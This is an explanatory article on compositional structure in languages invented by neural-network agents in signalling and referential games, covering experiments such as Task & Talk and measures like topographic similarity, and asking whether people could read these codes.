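# Compositional structure in languages invented by AI agents, and whether it makes them readable to people

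## How agents invent a language, and what it means to read one

An emergent language is a code that artificial agents develop while learning a shared task. Nobody assigns meanings to its symbols beforehand. The agents are usually small neural networks, and early in training their messages are noise. If training goes well, one network can later see a picture of a red square and send two or three arbitrary symbols that let another network pick that square out of a set of pictures. The symbols then have a use, and in that sense a meaning.

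The research began as a way to simulate the origins of human language. Around 2016, researchers started to build the agents from deep neural networks and took on a practical goal as well, which was to make machines whose messages people could follow or even answer. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a review of 181 publications, names communication between agents and humans as a fundamental goal of the field. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) found that researchers often cite this goal but few papers have experimented with it directly.

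Much of the hope that people could read agents' languages rests on compositional structure, which human languages have. English speakers build phrases out of reusable words, so someone who has never heard of a purple giraffe understands the phrase at once. If agents built their messages the same way, a person could perhaps learn the parts and then understand new messages. Whether that would work depends on how the language is structured and on what counts as reading it.

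### Two games

Nearly all the experiments derive from a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees something, called the referent, and produces a message about it. A receiver must act on the message, and the two win or lose together. The sender may receive the referent as a list of attributes, which are dimensions on which referents vary, such as colour, with values such as red or blue. The referent may also be a raw image, in which case the networks have to work out for themselves what varies.

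In a referential game, the receiver gets the message and a set of candidates, and has to pick out the referent from the distractors. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical one. The referents were 463 everyday concepts such as cat, sofa and car, each described by 573 yes-or-no attributes (has a tail, is black, has wheels). The sender could use an alphabet of 100 symbols. The receiver chose among five candidates, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. With messages of up to ten symbols, the receiver chose correctly 98.5 per cent of the time on the concepts in the training set.

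In a reconstruction game, the receiver must rebuild the referent from the message alone, for instance by reporting its colour and shape, with no line-up to choose from. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, May 2026), a survey of roughly ten years of this work, compares the two agents to the halves of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a compact code and then restores it. In the game, that code is a string of symbols. Other variants include multi-step games in which the receiver can ask for more information before it chooses, listed in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023).

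A neural network normally learns from error signals that flow backwards through every step of its computation, but these signals can't pass through the choice of one symbol from a list, because that choice changes in jumps rather than gradually. Researchers get round this either with REINFORCE, which makes a choice of symbols more probable when it led to reward, or with the "straight-through Gumbel softmax", which sends a definite symbol forwards but treats the choice as a smooth blend when errors flow back.

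In both games the agents are trained only to succeed at the task, and nothing in that training favours words a person would recognise. A referential game rewards any message that separates the target from its distractors, and very little information can be enough to do that. In one of the image games that Lazaridou and colleagues ran, with a single distractor, the agents succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time using just 13 distinct messages, for scenes that combined eight colours with five shapes. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes two agents that learned to communicate about photographs of some 500 kinds of object. When experimenters then gave them blobs of random visual noise, the agents communicated nearly as well, so they were probably using their symbols to compare shallow visual properties of the two images rather than to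 name objects such as dogs and cars.

### Parts and wholes

A language is compositional when the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. This idea is usually named after the logician Gottlob Frege, and Bailey and colleagues report that it is the most popular definition among researchers on emergent language. In a holistic language, the parts have no meaning of their own, so a learner has to memorise each message whole.

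Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) give examples of a compositional code and a holistic one in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*. In the compositional code, a gold square is "ef", a gold circle "ei", a yellow square "gf" and a yellow circle "gi". Words for gold objects start with e, and words for squares end with f. In the holistic code, the same four objects are "fa", "ef", "gg" and "ha". These letter pairs were drawn at random, so knowing three of them doesn't help with the fourth.

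Frege's definition is hard to apply to codes that nobody designed. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, call it so general as to be vacuous for their purposes, because even a very opaque code qualifies if the combining rule is odd enough. They propose a narrower test, naïve compositionality, which requires each symbol to refer to exactly one element of the input whatever symbols surround it, as each does in the gold-and-yellow code.

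Human languages go well beyond that, because what a word contributes can depend on the word it modifies. As Korbak and colleagues point out, "good" means something different in "good cook" than in "good climber", so a good cook is not simply someone who is both a cook and a good person. Languages invented by agents seldom have this property. When researchers call one compositional, they mostly mean that it has something like a colour word and something like a shape word, which can be combined freely.

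### One small world, two languages

Even this modest property is harder to define than it looks. We can see this by comparing two languages for a world of four referents: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square.

| Referent | Language 1 | Language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AC | AC |
| Red square | AD | BD |
| Blue circle | BC | BC |
| Blue square | BD | AD |

Each language gives every referent its own message, so both allow perfect communication, and we can't distinguish them by their scores in the game. In Language 1 the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape, but the messages in Language 2 look scrambled.

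Researchers usually measure the difference with topographic similarity, the correlation between how different two referents are and how different their messages are. Lazaridou and colleagues brought it into deep-learning research from earlier work on language evolution by Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby. In a compositional language, a small change in meaning should make a small change in the message. To compute topographic similarity, one takes every pair of referents (four referents make six pairs) and counts the attributes on which the two differ. One then counts the single-symbol edits needed to turn one message into the other, and correlates the two lists of counts.

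| Pair | Attributes that differ | Symbols that differ, Language 1 | Symbols that differ, Language 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The standard correlation is Spearman's, which works on ranks. Every column has four 1s and two 2s. The 1s each get rank 2.5 and the 2s each get rank 5.5, so they deviate from the average rank of 3.5 by −1 and 2. To calculate the correlation, we multiply each pair's two deviations, add up the six products, and divide by the sum of the squared deviations in one column, which is 4 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 12. For Language 1 the columns agree everywhere, so the products also add up to 12 and topographic similarity is 1.0, the maximum. For Language 2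 the products are −2, 1, −2, −2, 1 and −2, which add up to −6, so topographic similarity is −0.5.

That makes Language 2 look worse than a random assignment of these four messages, which would score zero on average, even though Language 2 follows a rule. Its second symbol names the shape, C for circles and D for squares. Its first symbol depends on both colour and shape, with A for red circles and blue squares and B for red squares and blue circles. We can call the A objects "matched" and the B objects "mixed". If we describe the four referents by match and shape instead of colour and shape, the pairs in the table differ on 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 attributes, in that order, which are exactly the numbers in the Language 2 column. This change of attributes, with the same messages, raises Language 2's topographic similarity to 1.0 and lowers Language 1's to −0.5.

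So a language is compositional only relative to a chosen set of attributes. Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, draw this conclusion from a near-identical example with red and green shapes. Some codes are still more structured than others. In a world of four referents, any one-to-one code of this form is regular under some pair of attributes, because each position splits the referents into two halves. The codes that Korbak and colleagues built had to cover 25 colours and 25 shapes, 625 objects in all. Attributes could still be invented to fit a random code on that scale, but listing which objects had them would take as long as writing out the whole dictionary.

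The choice of attributes also affects what a network can learn from a code. Kharitonov and Baroni wrote two languages by hand for a world with two attributes of 31 values each. In one, the two symbols represented the two values. In the other, a larger relative of Language 2, they represented the difference and the sum of the values, wrapping round at 31, so a receiver needed both symbols to recover either value. They then trained receivers and tested them on combinations absent from training. When the task was to report the original values, receivers got 97 per cent right with the plain language and 8 per cent with the mixed one (for the LSTM, a standard network for reading sequences). When the task was to report the difference and the sum, they got 6 per cent right with the plain language and 97 per cent with the mixed one. Human readers presumably have their own list of attributes, which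 includes colour and shape but very likely not "matched".

### What tips agents towards one language

Languages 1 and 2 serve the agents equally well, so something other than success must determine which one they develop. Anything in the agents, training, data or task that makes learners more likely to settle on some solutions than on others that fit equally well is called an inductive bias.

Kuciński and colleagues proved that agents need an inductive bias to develop a compositional language. If all four referents appear equally often, swapping the red square with the blue square leaves the statistics of the data unchanged. The same swap turns Language 1 into Language 2. The frequencies therefore cannot favour colour and shape over match and shape, so the preference must come from the agents, the training method, or the form in which the data reach the agents.

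One bias they studied is noise. Suppose each symbol has a 10 per cent chance of flipping on its way to the receiver (A to B, C to D, or the reverse), and the agents lose a point for every attribute the receiver gets wrong. In Language 1, each flip makes one attribute wrong, so the expected loss is 0.2 points per message. In Language 2, a flip in the second position makes both attributes wrong, as when AC, the red circle, becomes AD, the blue square. The expected loss rises to 0.28 points.

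Kuciński and colleagues proved a general version. When the penalty grows with the number of wrong attributes and the noise stays below a threshold (one half when each position has two possible symbols), the best one-to-one languages are exactly the compositional ones. In their experiments with images and real networks, some noise levels helped, and the useful range depended on the model and the data. The penalty in the theorem counts mistakes about particular attributes, which the experimenter chooses in advance.

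The format of the agents' input also biases the language they invent. Lazaridou and colleagues found more structure in messages when agents received lists of attributes than when they received pixels. Even untrained, their networks produced somewhat similar messages for similar attribute lists, because networks of this kind tend to turn similar inputs into similar outputs.

Bailey and colleagues group the biases that researchers have tried into four kinds: the architecture of the agents, the optimisation method, the design of the game, and pressures that people also face, such as having few words for many meanings or having to pass the language on to newcomers. The experiments mostly start from blank networks, typically with fewer than six million parameters, even though large language models are already fluent in human languages. Bailey and colleagues explain that language models have absorbed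 enormous amounts of compositional text, so watching them compose messages reveals little about what would lead a network to start composing.

### Three things "readable" can mean

Researchers often offer compositional structure as a route to codes that people can understand, and the word "understand" covers some quite different abilities.

An analyst decodes an invented language by working out what the symbols mean from a record of messages, usually with the true attributes known. Lazaridou and Baroni liken this to linguistic fieldwork among "an alien race". The analyst may not know where one word stops and the next begins, and cannot assume that a symbol keeps its meaning across contexts. The results tend to be partial. In the 463-concept game, Lazaridou and colleagues noticed that the messages for 32 per cent of mammals started with the same two symbols, and those for 36 per cent of vehicles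 started with a different pair. Those prefixes look like category words, but most mammals and most vehicles lacked them. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) says that interpretation still requires a lot of manual analysis, and proposes an algorithm to do some of it.

Learnability for people is how quickly and accurately they acquire a language from examples. The evidence from agents is suggestive at best. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) tested neural networks rather than people, and found that the more compositional a code was, the more easily new networks learned it, even networks with a different architecture from the original agents.

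Comprehension of new messages is a person's ability to interpret messages they haven't seen before. Someone who has learned AC, AD and BC in Language 1 can work out that BD means a blue square. In Language 2, the same person would infer from AC and BC that A means red and B means blue, but BD means a red square, so they would have to work out the letters' meanings again.

At first sight, there is a strong case that compositionality makes an invented language easier to read. A world with three attributes of four values each has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 referents. A holistic language needs a separate entry for each, while a compositional one needs only 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 words and a rule for their order. With ten values per attribute, the holistic language needs 1,000 entries and the compositional one 30 words. Each word in the smaller world appears in 16 of the 64 messages, so an analyst has plenty of chances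 to test a guess about its meaning. A learner has fewer items to memorise. A reader who knows the words can also interpret new combinations of them, but would have no basis for interpreting a new holistic message.

All of this assumes that the reader can find the parts and that the parts match attributes a person would think of. Language 2 is perfectly regular, but its parts don't match such attributes. A reader can also have one of these abilities without another. An analyst with a computer and the full list of true attributes can decode Language 2, or a much larger code of the same kind, even if nobody could learn it in an afternoon. Most people could memorise a holistic code of four messages in a minute, but they couldn't interpret a fifth message.

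### What the field has measured

Bailey and colleagues tabulated how the 35 main studies in their survey assessed compositionality. Twenty-six used topographic similarity. Twenty-six, many of them the same studies, tested generalisation, meaning whether agents could communicate successfully about combinations of familiar attribute values that were absent from training. In 20 studies, the researchers inspected the messages by eye, typically in a chart or a table that set messages beside referents. Twelve studies used other methods.

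Researchers measure compositionality with formulas. Positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement measure how consistently each position or each symbol refers to a single attribute, and tree reconstruction error measures how well an explicitly compositional model can reproduce the messages. Despite its name, human compositional entropy is also calculated from messages and attributes. It is related to an existing formula but takes less computation.

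The survey has no category for tests with human readers. The closest is visual inspection, which is done by researchers who know the attributes and have the whole record in front of them. Their decoding does not show how well an outsider could learn the language or interpret an unfamiliar message. Because the survey is about compositionality, the missing category does not prove that nobody has ever shown agents' messages to people. Boldt and Mortensen did find a handful of attempts, which they class as proofs of concept. In one, people interpreted a message by seeing where it fell on a labelled map of other messages.

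The popular measures are a poor guide to whether people can read a language. Topographic similarity normally requires knowing the attributes in advance, and *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) objects that it provides no mapping from the agents' words to human concepts, even when the score is high. It can also give a low score to a language that people would read easily. "Sofa" and "couch" are far apart as strings but nearly identical in meaning, and Bailey and colleagues note that synonyms, words with several meanings and free word order all lower the score, although all three are common in human languages. Korbak and colleagues tried seven measures on nine hand-made codes and found that most of them, including topographic similarity, gave low marks to codes that were regular in some less obvious way, such as relatives of Language 2. Only tree reconstruction error gave high marks to all the regular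 codes.

A low mark for Language 2 may be a fair guide to whether people could read it, but it is misleading about whether the language has any structure. Bailey and colleagues recommend that the field adopt topographic similarity and generalisation as its standard measures, with new versions of topographic similarity that tolerate synonyms and free word order. Neither measure involves a person. Boldt and Mortensen say researchers still need to test empirically the intuition that emergent codes made of discrete symbols are easier to interpret than the strings of numbers that networks could otherwise exchange.

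## Limiting vocabulary and memory: the Task & Talk experiment

By 2017, several groups had reported that agents trained only to cooperate were inventing languages people could interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) argued in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* that such languages were much harder to produce than these reports suggested. They built a game called Task & Talk and tightened its rules step by step until the agents developed a compositional language.

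The game has two players, a questioner and an answerer. The answerer sees an object with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as dotted or solid, which makes 64 possible objects. The questioner can't see the object but has the task of finding out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. The questioner sends one symbol, the answerer replies with one, and they repeat this once. The questioner then names the two values. Both agents gain 1 point if both values are right and lose 10 otherwise. The answerer isn't told the task, so the two were supposed to have to exchange information in both directions.

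Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on four-fifths of the objects and tested them on the rest, which combined familiar colours, shapes and styles in new ways. In all three versions of the game, the agents reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training objects, but their results on new objects varied widely.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory | Both attributes right | At least one right |
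|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased each round | 74.4% | 94.9% |

A questioner that guessed among the four values of each attribute would get both attributes right 6.25 per cent of the time and at least one right about 44 per cent of the time.

### Three codes

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies to identify the whole object. The questioner then picked out the two attributes it needed. The replies 14 and 31 together meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 and 1. Two symbols from a set of 64 make 4,096 pairs, which allowed several pairs to mean the same object. No part of these replies stood for red, so the answerer had no agreed reply for an object it hadn't seen in training. A person would need a dictionary with at least 64 entries to read the replies,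 and would have the same trouble with objects missing from training.

In the next version, the answerer had 12 symbols, enough for one per colour, shape and style, and the questioner had three, enough for one per attribute. Instead, the questioner used its first symbol to announce the whole task: X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, Z for colour and style. Its second symbol had no consistent use. The answerer then had 12 × 12 = 144 possible pairs of replies for 16 combinations of values, so it assigned pairs of replies to whole combinations rather than a symbol to each value.

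In an invented example, the answerer's two replies after the question Y are (1, 1) for a blue triangle, (1, 2) for a red star and (2, 1) for a green circle. A second reply of 1 then means "blue triangle" if the first reply was 1, and "green circle" if it was 2. After the question X, the same replies describe styles and shapes instead. The answerer can use such a code because it remembers the earlier question and its own first reply. A human reader would have to keep track of both too, and an analyst who only counted which attributes went with the symbol 1 would find no stable meaning.

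A code like this has 48 entries, 16 for each pair of attributes. Knowing one entry doesn't help with another, so agents that learn about red squares learn nothing about red stars. These agents did somewhat better on new objects than those with 64 symbols, because the answerer now knew which attributes to describe, but they still failed more than half the time. Kottur and colleagues found the language very difficult to interpret.

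For the last version, they cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and reset its memory after each round, so that it could no longer tell the first round from the second. The questioner now used X to ask for colour, Y for shape and Z for style, and the answerer's replies were consistent. These are its replies for colour and shape:

| Reply | After X (colour) | After Y (shape) |
|---|---|---|
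| 1 | Blue | Triangle |
| 2 | Purple | Square |
| 3 | Green | Circle |
| 4 | Red | Star |

To find the shape and colour of a filled red square, the questioner sends Y (shape) and gets 2 (square), then sends X (colour) and gets 4 (red). An answer's meaning still depends on context, but only on the question just before it, so 4 means red after X and star after Y. A reader can learn the whole language from 15 entries (three questions and four answers to each) and can then follow an exchange about an object that has never come up before. Kottur and colleagues reached this conclusion by inspecting the dialogues and did not test the language on outside readers.

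The agents still got about a quarter of the new cases wrong. Usually the questioner asked the right questions but the answerer gave a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong colour. A person who knew the code would have understood the message but formed a false belief about the object.

### Why the last version worked

The final rules allow almost no other code. Suppose the questioner always asks the same two questions for a given task, as it did here. An answerer without memory gives the same reply to a repeated question, so the two questions must differ. Each question has four possible replies, which makes 16 pairs of replies, and each task has 16 possible solutions, such as "red square". To win every time, the agents must use each pair for exactly one solution, so the replies cannot also convey the third attribute. The pair of questions that reveals colour and shape therefore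 does not work for a task that involves style.

Three questions make only three pairs (XY, XZ and YZ), so each pair has to stand for one combination of attributes. The questioner used Y both in tasks about colour and shape and in tasks about shape and style. The replies to Y can depend only on attributes that both tasks ask about, so they depend on shape alone. The same reasoning ties X to colour and Z to style, and the compositional code is the only one that wins for all 64 objects.

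This no longer holds if the answerer has a memory, even with four symbols. The questioner can announce the task with its first symbol, and the answerer can match its 16 pairs of replies to the 16 solutions in any order.

Erasing the memory may have mattered less than this suggests. Kottur and colleagues shrank the vocabulary and erased the memory in the same step, so their results can't separate the two effects. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, tested the missing combinations of vocabulary size and memory, with 16 trials for each. They also got their best results with few symbols and no memory. But for a single pair of agents, removing the memory made no difference with either a small or a large vocabulary. In groups of agents, it helped modestly if the vocabulary was small and did modest harm if it was large.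 Lazaridou and Baroni had taken the original experiment as a hint that memory limits are worth building into agents, but in the later trials the small vocabulary seems to have mattered more.

Cogswell and colleagues also criticized the original test. It used one random selection of objects, and the published results left out the variation between runs, which turned out to be considerable. Agents could also do well on it with a code that was only partly compositional. An answerer with one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled" can describe a filled red triangle it has never seen, without having a word for red. Their stricter test therefore held back every object with a certain pair of values, such as all green dotted objects, and agents did much worse on it.

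### A richer world that rewarded popular words

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) was among the papers that had reported a compositional language. The agents were coloured particles that moved around a two-dimensional space containing coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a landmark or look at it. The agents had no shared coordinates, so they had to refer to landmarks by their properties. At every moment, an agent could emit a symbol or stay silent.

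With two agents, a typical message was a symbol that Mordatch and Abbeel labelled GOTO, followed by one they labelled GREEN. The verb came first because the listener could start moving before receiving its destination. With three agents, symbols for the agents also appeared, and word order became free. When there was only one landmark, the agents developed no word for it, because it was the only possible destination.

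Nobody told the agents to use separate words for actions and places, but the training favoured a small vocabulary. The limit of 20 symbols still left room for a holistic language, because the agents had so few things to say. Mordatch and Abbeel tried a lower limit, but training got stuck on languages that merged different concepts. They kept the limit of 20 and rewarded agents for using symbols that were already popular. The reward for each use of a symbol was roughly the logarithm of that symbol's share of all uses so far. A symbol with a fifth of all uses scored about −1.6 and one with a hundredth scored about −4.6, so agents did better by reusing the common one. Agents also lost some reward for every utterance and gained extra reward for predicting one another's goals.

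Mordatch and Abbeel named the pressure to keep the vocabulary small as one reason for the compositional structure, along with training in many different situations at once. So their result doesn't really contradict Task & Talk, since in both experiments the agents started to combine words when the designers prevented or penalized a large vocabulary.

Bailey and colleagues contrast this result with a 2020 experiment by Luna and colleagues, in which penalizing both vocabulary and message length made agents worse at describing new combinations. They suspect that the length penalty was the cause. That seems plausible, because a message made of several parts needs room for them.

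Mordatch and Abbeel's evidence about their agents' language came mostly from labels they attached to the symbols by hand. Keresztury and Bruni (2020), in *Compositional properties of emergent languages in deep learning*, objected that this is feasible only for tiny vocabularies, and that researchers should test agents on new combinations before calling their language compositional. Their agents had to pick out an image by the arrangement of the letters in it, and succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. The messages had recurring phrases, a bit like human collocations. But when Keresztury and Bruni trained a classifier to identify an image's letters from the messages, it failed. They concluded that agents probably need some extra supervision of their language.

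### Where the attributes come from

Besides having a small vocabulary, the agents in Task & Talk never had to discover which attributes mattered. The answerer received colour, shape and style as three separate inputs, and every task asked for two of them by name.

A small vocabulary can't supply that information. A scrambled code needs no more symbols than a plain one, and agents earn the same reward for identifying the object with either. This is why Kuciński and colleagues could prove that some inductive bias is necessary.

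Kuciński and colleagues also showed this in an experiment. The sender saw images of objects in four colours and four shapes and sent two symbols to the receiver, which had two separate outputs, normally one for colour and one for shape. For this test, the researchers kept the images the same but randomly reassigned the 16 combinations of colour and shape to new pairs of labels, so that a red cube and a blue ball might share a first label. The agents then developed languages that were compositional in the new labels, and therefore not in colour and shape. Agents in this set-up evidently develop symbols for whatever the receiver has to report, even attributes that a person would find meaningless.

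### Noise in theory and in training

Kuciński and colleagues proved that noise favours compositional codes as long as a symbol is more likely to arrive intact than to turn into any particular other symbol. With five symbols, this allows for noise levels up to 80 per cent. When they trained networks on the images, with 100 runs at each noise level, noise was useful over a far narrower range.

| Chance that a symbol changes | Topographic similarity | Accuracy |
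|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.79 | 97% |
| 10% | 0.87 | 89% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 75% |
| 30% | 0.74 | 59% |

The theorem compares finished languages and assumes that the receiver already knows the code. In practice, the receiver has to learn the code from the damaged messages, and at 30 per cent noise about half the two-symbol messages contain an error. At 10 per cent noise, 80 of the 100 runs exceeded 85 per cent accuracy, but only four did at 30 per cent noise. Even at the best noise level, accuracy was eight points lower than with no noise.

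Noise also accounted for a fairly small part of the structure. The agents scored 0.79 without any noise, whereas a random one-to-one code of this size would average less than 0.2. Most of the structure must have come from other features of the set-up, and Kuciński and colleagues found that the receiver's separate output for each attribute had the strongest effect.

A smaller vocabulary gave worse results in this experiment. The standard five symbols per position allowed 25 messages for the 16 combinations. With four symbols, which allow exactly 16 messages, accuracy without noise fell to 71 per cent and topographic similarity to 0.74. Mordatch and Abbeel had similar trouble with a lower limit on vocabulary. Networks seem to need some spare symbols while they are developing a language, even if the finished language could work without them.

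The structure didn't automatically extend to new objects either. Kuciński and colleagues trained agents at 10 per cent noise with four of the 16 combinations missing. When the agents were then shown the missing ones, their messages didn't follow the pattern of the rest. Most of the improvement from further training came within about 50 updates, but a human reader who had learned the pattern would have misread the first messages about those objects.

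### Bigger agents and wider channels

Small vocabularies and missing memory both reduce what agents can store. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) generalised this idea in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*. A compositional code has fewer entries to remember than a holistic one but can need longer messages. With five colours and five shapes, giving each of the 25 objects its own number takes five bits (zeros or ones), while numbering the colours and shapes separately takes three bits each, or six in all. The compositional code therefore needs more bandwidth, the amount of information a message can carry.

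They therefore expected compositional languages to appear when the channel was wide enough and the agents were large enough to learn the rules but too small to memorise everything. They tested this with a million possible referents, each described by six attributes with ten possible values. The messages had 19 to 25 bits, and the networks had about 72,000 to 1.5 million parameters. Giving every referent its own message takes at least 20 bits, and a code with separate bits for each attribute takes 24.

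The experiments confirmed the lower limits. No network succeeded with 20 bits or fewer, and perfectly compositional codes appeared only once the channel was wide enough for them. Larger networks could succeed with fewer bits than smaller ones, but only by using codes that were not fully compositional. The experiments also confirmed that learning a compositional code takes less capacity than learning a holistic one.

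Resnick and colleagues did not find the predicted upper limit on network size. One network with 971,400 parameters did memorise its training data, scoring 100 per cent on it and zero on new combinations, but this was rare, and most of the largest networks generalised well. Reducing the number of attributes from six to four, which left far fewer referents to memorise, didn't reveal a limit either. The researchers suggest that even their largest networks may have been too small to memorise so much, or that this type of network tends to produce compositional codes anyway.

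This experiment gives little support to the idea that agents compose messages because they can't memorise them. Bailey and colleagues infer that a compositional code can be easier to learn even for a network with room to memorise. However, the agents received the six attributes as separate inputs, which made a compositional code easier to learn.

### What "naturally" and "imposed" can mean

Whether compositional languages arise naturally depends on what "naturally" means. In all these experiments, the agents settled the meanings of their symbols themselves, with no compositional message to copy, so in a weak sense even the final Task & Talk code arose naturally. Kottur and colleagues used the word in a stronger sense, that the need to succeed at a task is enough, and their first two versions of the game are good evidence against this. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*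 similarly found that the need to communicate about new combinations did not produce compositionality by itself. "Naturally" could also mean that a compositional language arises with nothing in the agents, the data or the training to favour it, which the proof by Kuciński and colleagues rules out.

"Imposed" has an equally broad meaning. Some researchers reward compositional structure directly, for instance by adding an approximation of topographic similarity to the training objective. Under the final rules of Task & Talk, only a compositional code can work perfectly, though the rules don't explicitly require one. Channel noise and the bonus for popular symbols impose structure less strictly, because agents can still use other codes but earn less reward for them.

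The designer usually also imposes the attributes, through the inputs, the tasks or the outputs. The experiment with reassigned labels suggests that the choice of attributes may matter more for people trying to read the language than the pressure to be compositional.

In their 2026 survey, Bailey and colleagues conclude that a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings is "clearly necessary" for compositionality to emerge. It isn't sufficient, because agents with 12 answer symbols for 64 objects still produced a scrambled code. The evidence that it is necessary also comes from small networks in simple worlds, and Bailey and colleagues warn that such findings may not hold for larger agents. Agents with 64 symbols could use only a few of them compositionally, but they have little reason to. Cogswell and colleagues improved performance on new combinations even with 64 symbols by regularly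 replacing some of the agents with beginners, although this doesn't prove that the resulting language was compositional.

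## Languages that generalise without looking compositional

In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues found agents that described new combinations almost perfectly in languages with no reusable parts that anyone could identify. This casts doubt on a test that Kottur and colleagues used as part of judging the languages in Task & Talk, which was whether agents could describe new objects. Passing that test would show that a language has meaningful parts only if receivers couldn't interpret new messages without them.

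Their agents played a reconstruction game. The sender saw a referent with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and sent a fixed-length message from which the receiver had to report every value. The smallest world had 25 referents and the largest 10,000. For each combination of world, vocabulary and message length, the researchers trained ten pairs of agents from different random starting points. They trained the agents on 90 per cent of the referents and tested them on the rest, so agents that had seen blue triangles and red circles might first see a blue circle in the test. They analysed only the pairs that got more than 99.9 per cent of the training referents right.

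### Two ways of combining words

English word order shows each word's role in "red triangle", but it doesn't affect the meaning of "cats and dogs". Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues devised a measure for each kind of structure, to use alongside topographic similarity.

Positional disentanglement measures how far each position in a message is devoted to a single attribute:

posdis = the average, over all positions, of [I(position; top attribute) − I(position; second attribute)] ÷ H(position)

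H is entropy, or how unpredictable the symbol in that position is. I is mutual information, or how much knowing the symbol reduces uncertainty about an attribute. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is enough to distinguish between two equally likely options. The top attribute is the one with the highest mutual information for that position. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) uses the same formula, but replaces the symbol in a position with the number of times a given symbol occurs anywhere in the message, and averages over symbols instead of positions.

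In a free-order code, A means red, B means blue, C means circle and D means square, and the sender randomly chooses whether the colour or the shape comes first.

| Referent | Fixed-order code | Free-order code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AA | AC or CA |
| Red square | AB | AD or DA |
| Blue circle | BA | BC or CB |
| Blue square | BB | BD or DB |

In the fixed-order code, the first position has an entropy of 1 bit. It reveals the colour completely (1 bit) and nothing about the shape, so it scores (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1. The second position does the same for shape and also scores 1, so posdis is 1. In the free-order code, the first position can hold any of four letters, so its entropy is 2 bits. It reveals the colour half the time and the shape half the time, so it gives an average of half a bit about each. The second position works the same way, so both score (0.5 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0, and posdis is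 0.

Bosdis gives the opposite result, with the free-order code scoring 1 and the fixed-order code scoring 0. In the free-order code, a message contains one A if the object is red and none if it is blue, so the count of A scores 1, as do the counts of the other three letters. In the fixed-order code, the number of As across the four objects is 2, 1, 1 and 0. This count has an entropy of 1.5 bits and carries half a bit of information about each attribute, so its score is (0.5 − 0.5) ÷ 1.5 = 0, and the count of B scores the same.

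A person could learn either code in a minute, yet each gets the lowest possible score on one of the measures. Language 2 scores 0.5 on both measures. Its second symbol gives the shape, but its first symbol depends on whether colour and shape "match", so by itself it gives no information about either.

### Larger worlds

Agents could describe new combinations if their world was large enough. Across the experiments, the rank correlation between the number of referents and accuracy on new combinations was 0.86. With two attributes of ten values each, agents got none of the new combinations right, even when the researchers made the networks smaller to discourage memorising. With 100 values each, accuracy was often close to perfect. It made no significant difference whether a world was large because it had many attributes or because each attribute had many values.

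Larger worlds also supply more training examples, so the researchers ran a further test with the number of examples fixed. They drew 10,000 referents from worlds with 100, 140 and 200 values for each of two attributes. These covered every combination in the smallest world but only a quarter of them in the largest. Accuracy on new combinations fell from 92.7 to 66.7 and then 22.8 per cent as the worlds grew. The researchers concluded that agents need to see each value alongside many different values of the other attribute. The comparison is imperfect because the worlds also differed in which codes would fit in a message. Messages had three positions and 100 symbols, so in the two larger worlds one position could not name every value of an attribute, and a code with separate positions for each attribute would have needed four.

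This result casts doubt on how much one can learn from Task & Talk, which had only 64 objects. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues advise researchers to try a larger world before concluding that agents need special constraints to generalise. They also found that in worlds of 625 referents or more, the smallest channel that worked allowed on average 5.9 times as many messages as there were referents, and enlarging it further did no harm. The agents still had to combine symbols, because they had far fewer symbols than referents.

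### Two codes with the same score

The second result was that agents' success with new combinations was almost unrelated to how compositional their language appeared. The researchers looked for a correlation separately in 141 settings and found a significant one, for any of the three measures, in only four. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because with ten runs a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant at the level they used, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

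The individual languages are better evidence that a language can generalise without looking compositional. In one setting, with two attributes of 100 values each and messages of three symbols, many pairs of agents got more than 98 per cent of new combinations right. Their languages scored from 0.02 to 0.72 on positional disentanglement, from 0.03 to 0.4 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement and from 0.11 to 0.64 on topographic similarity.

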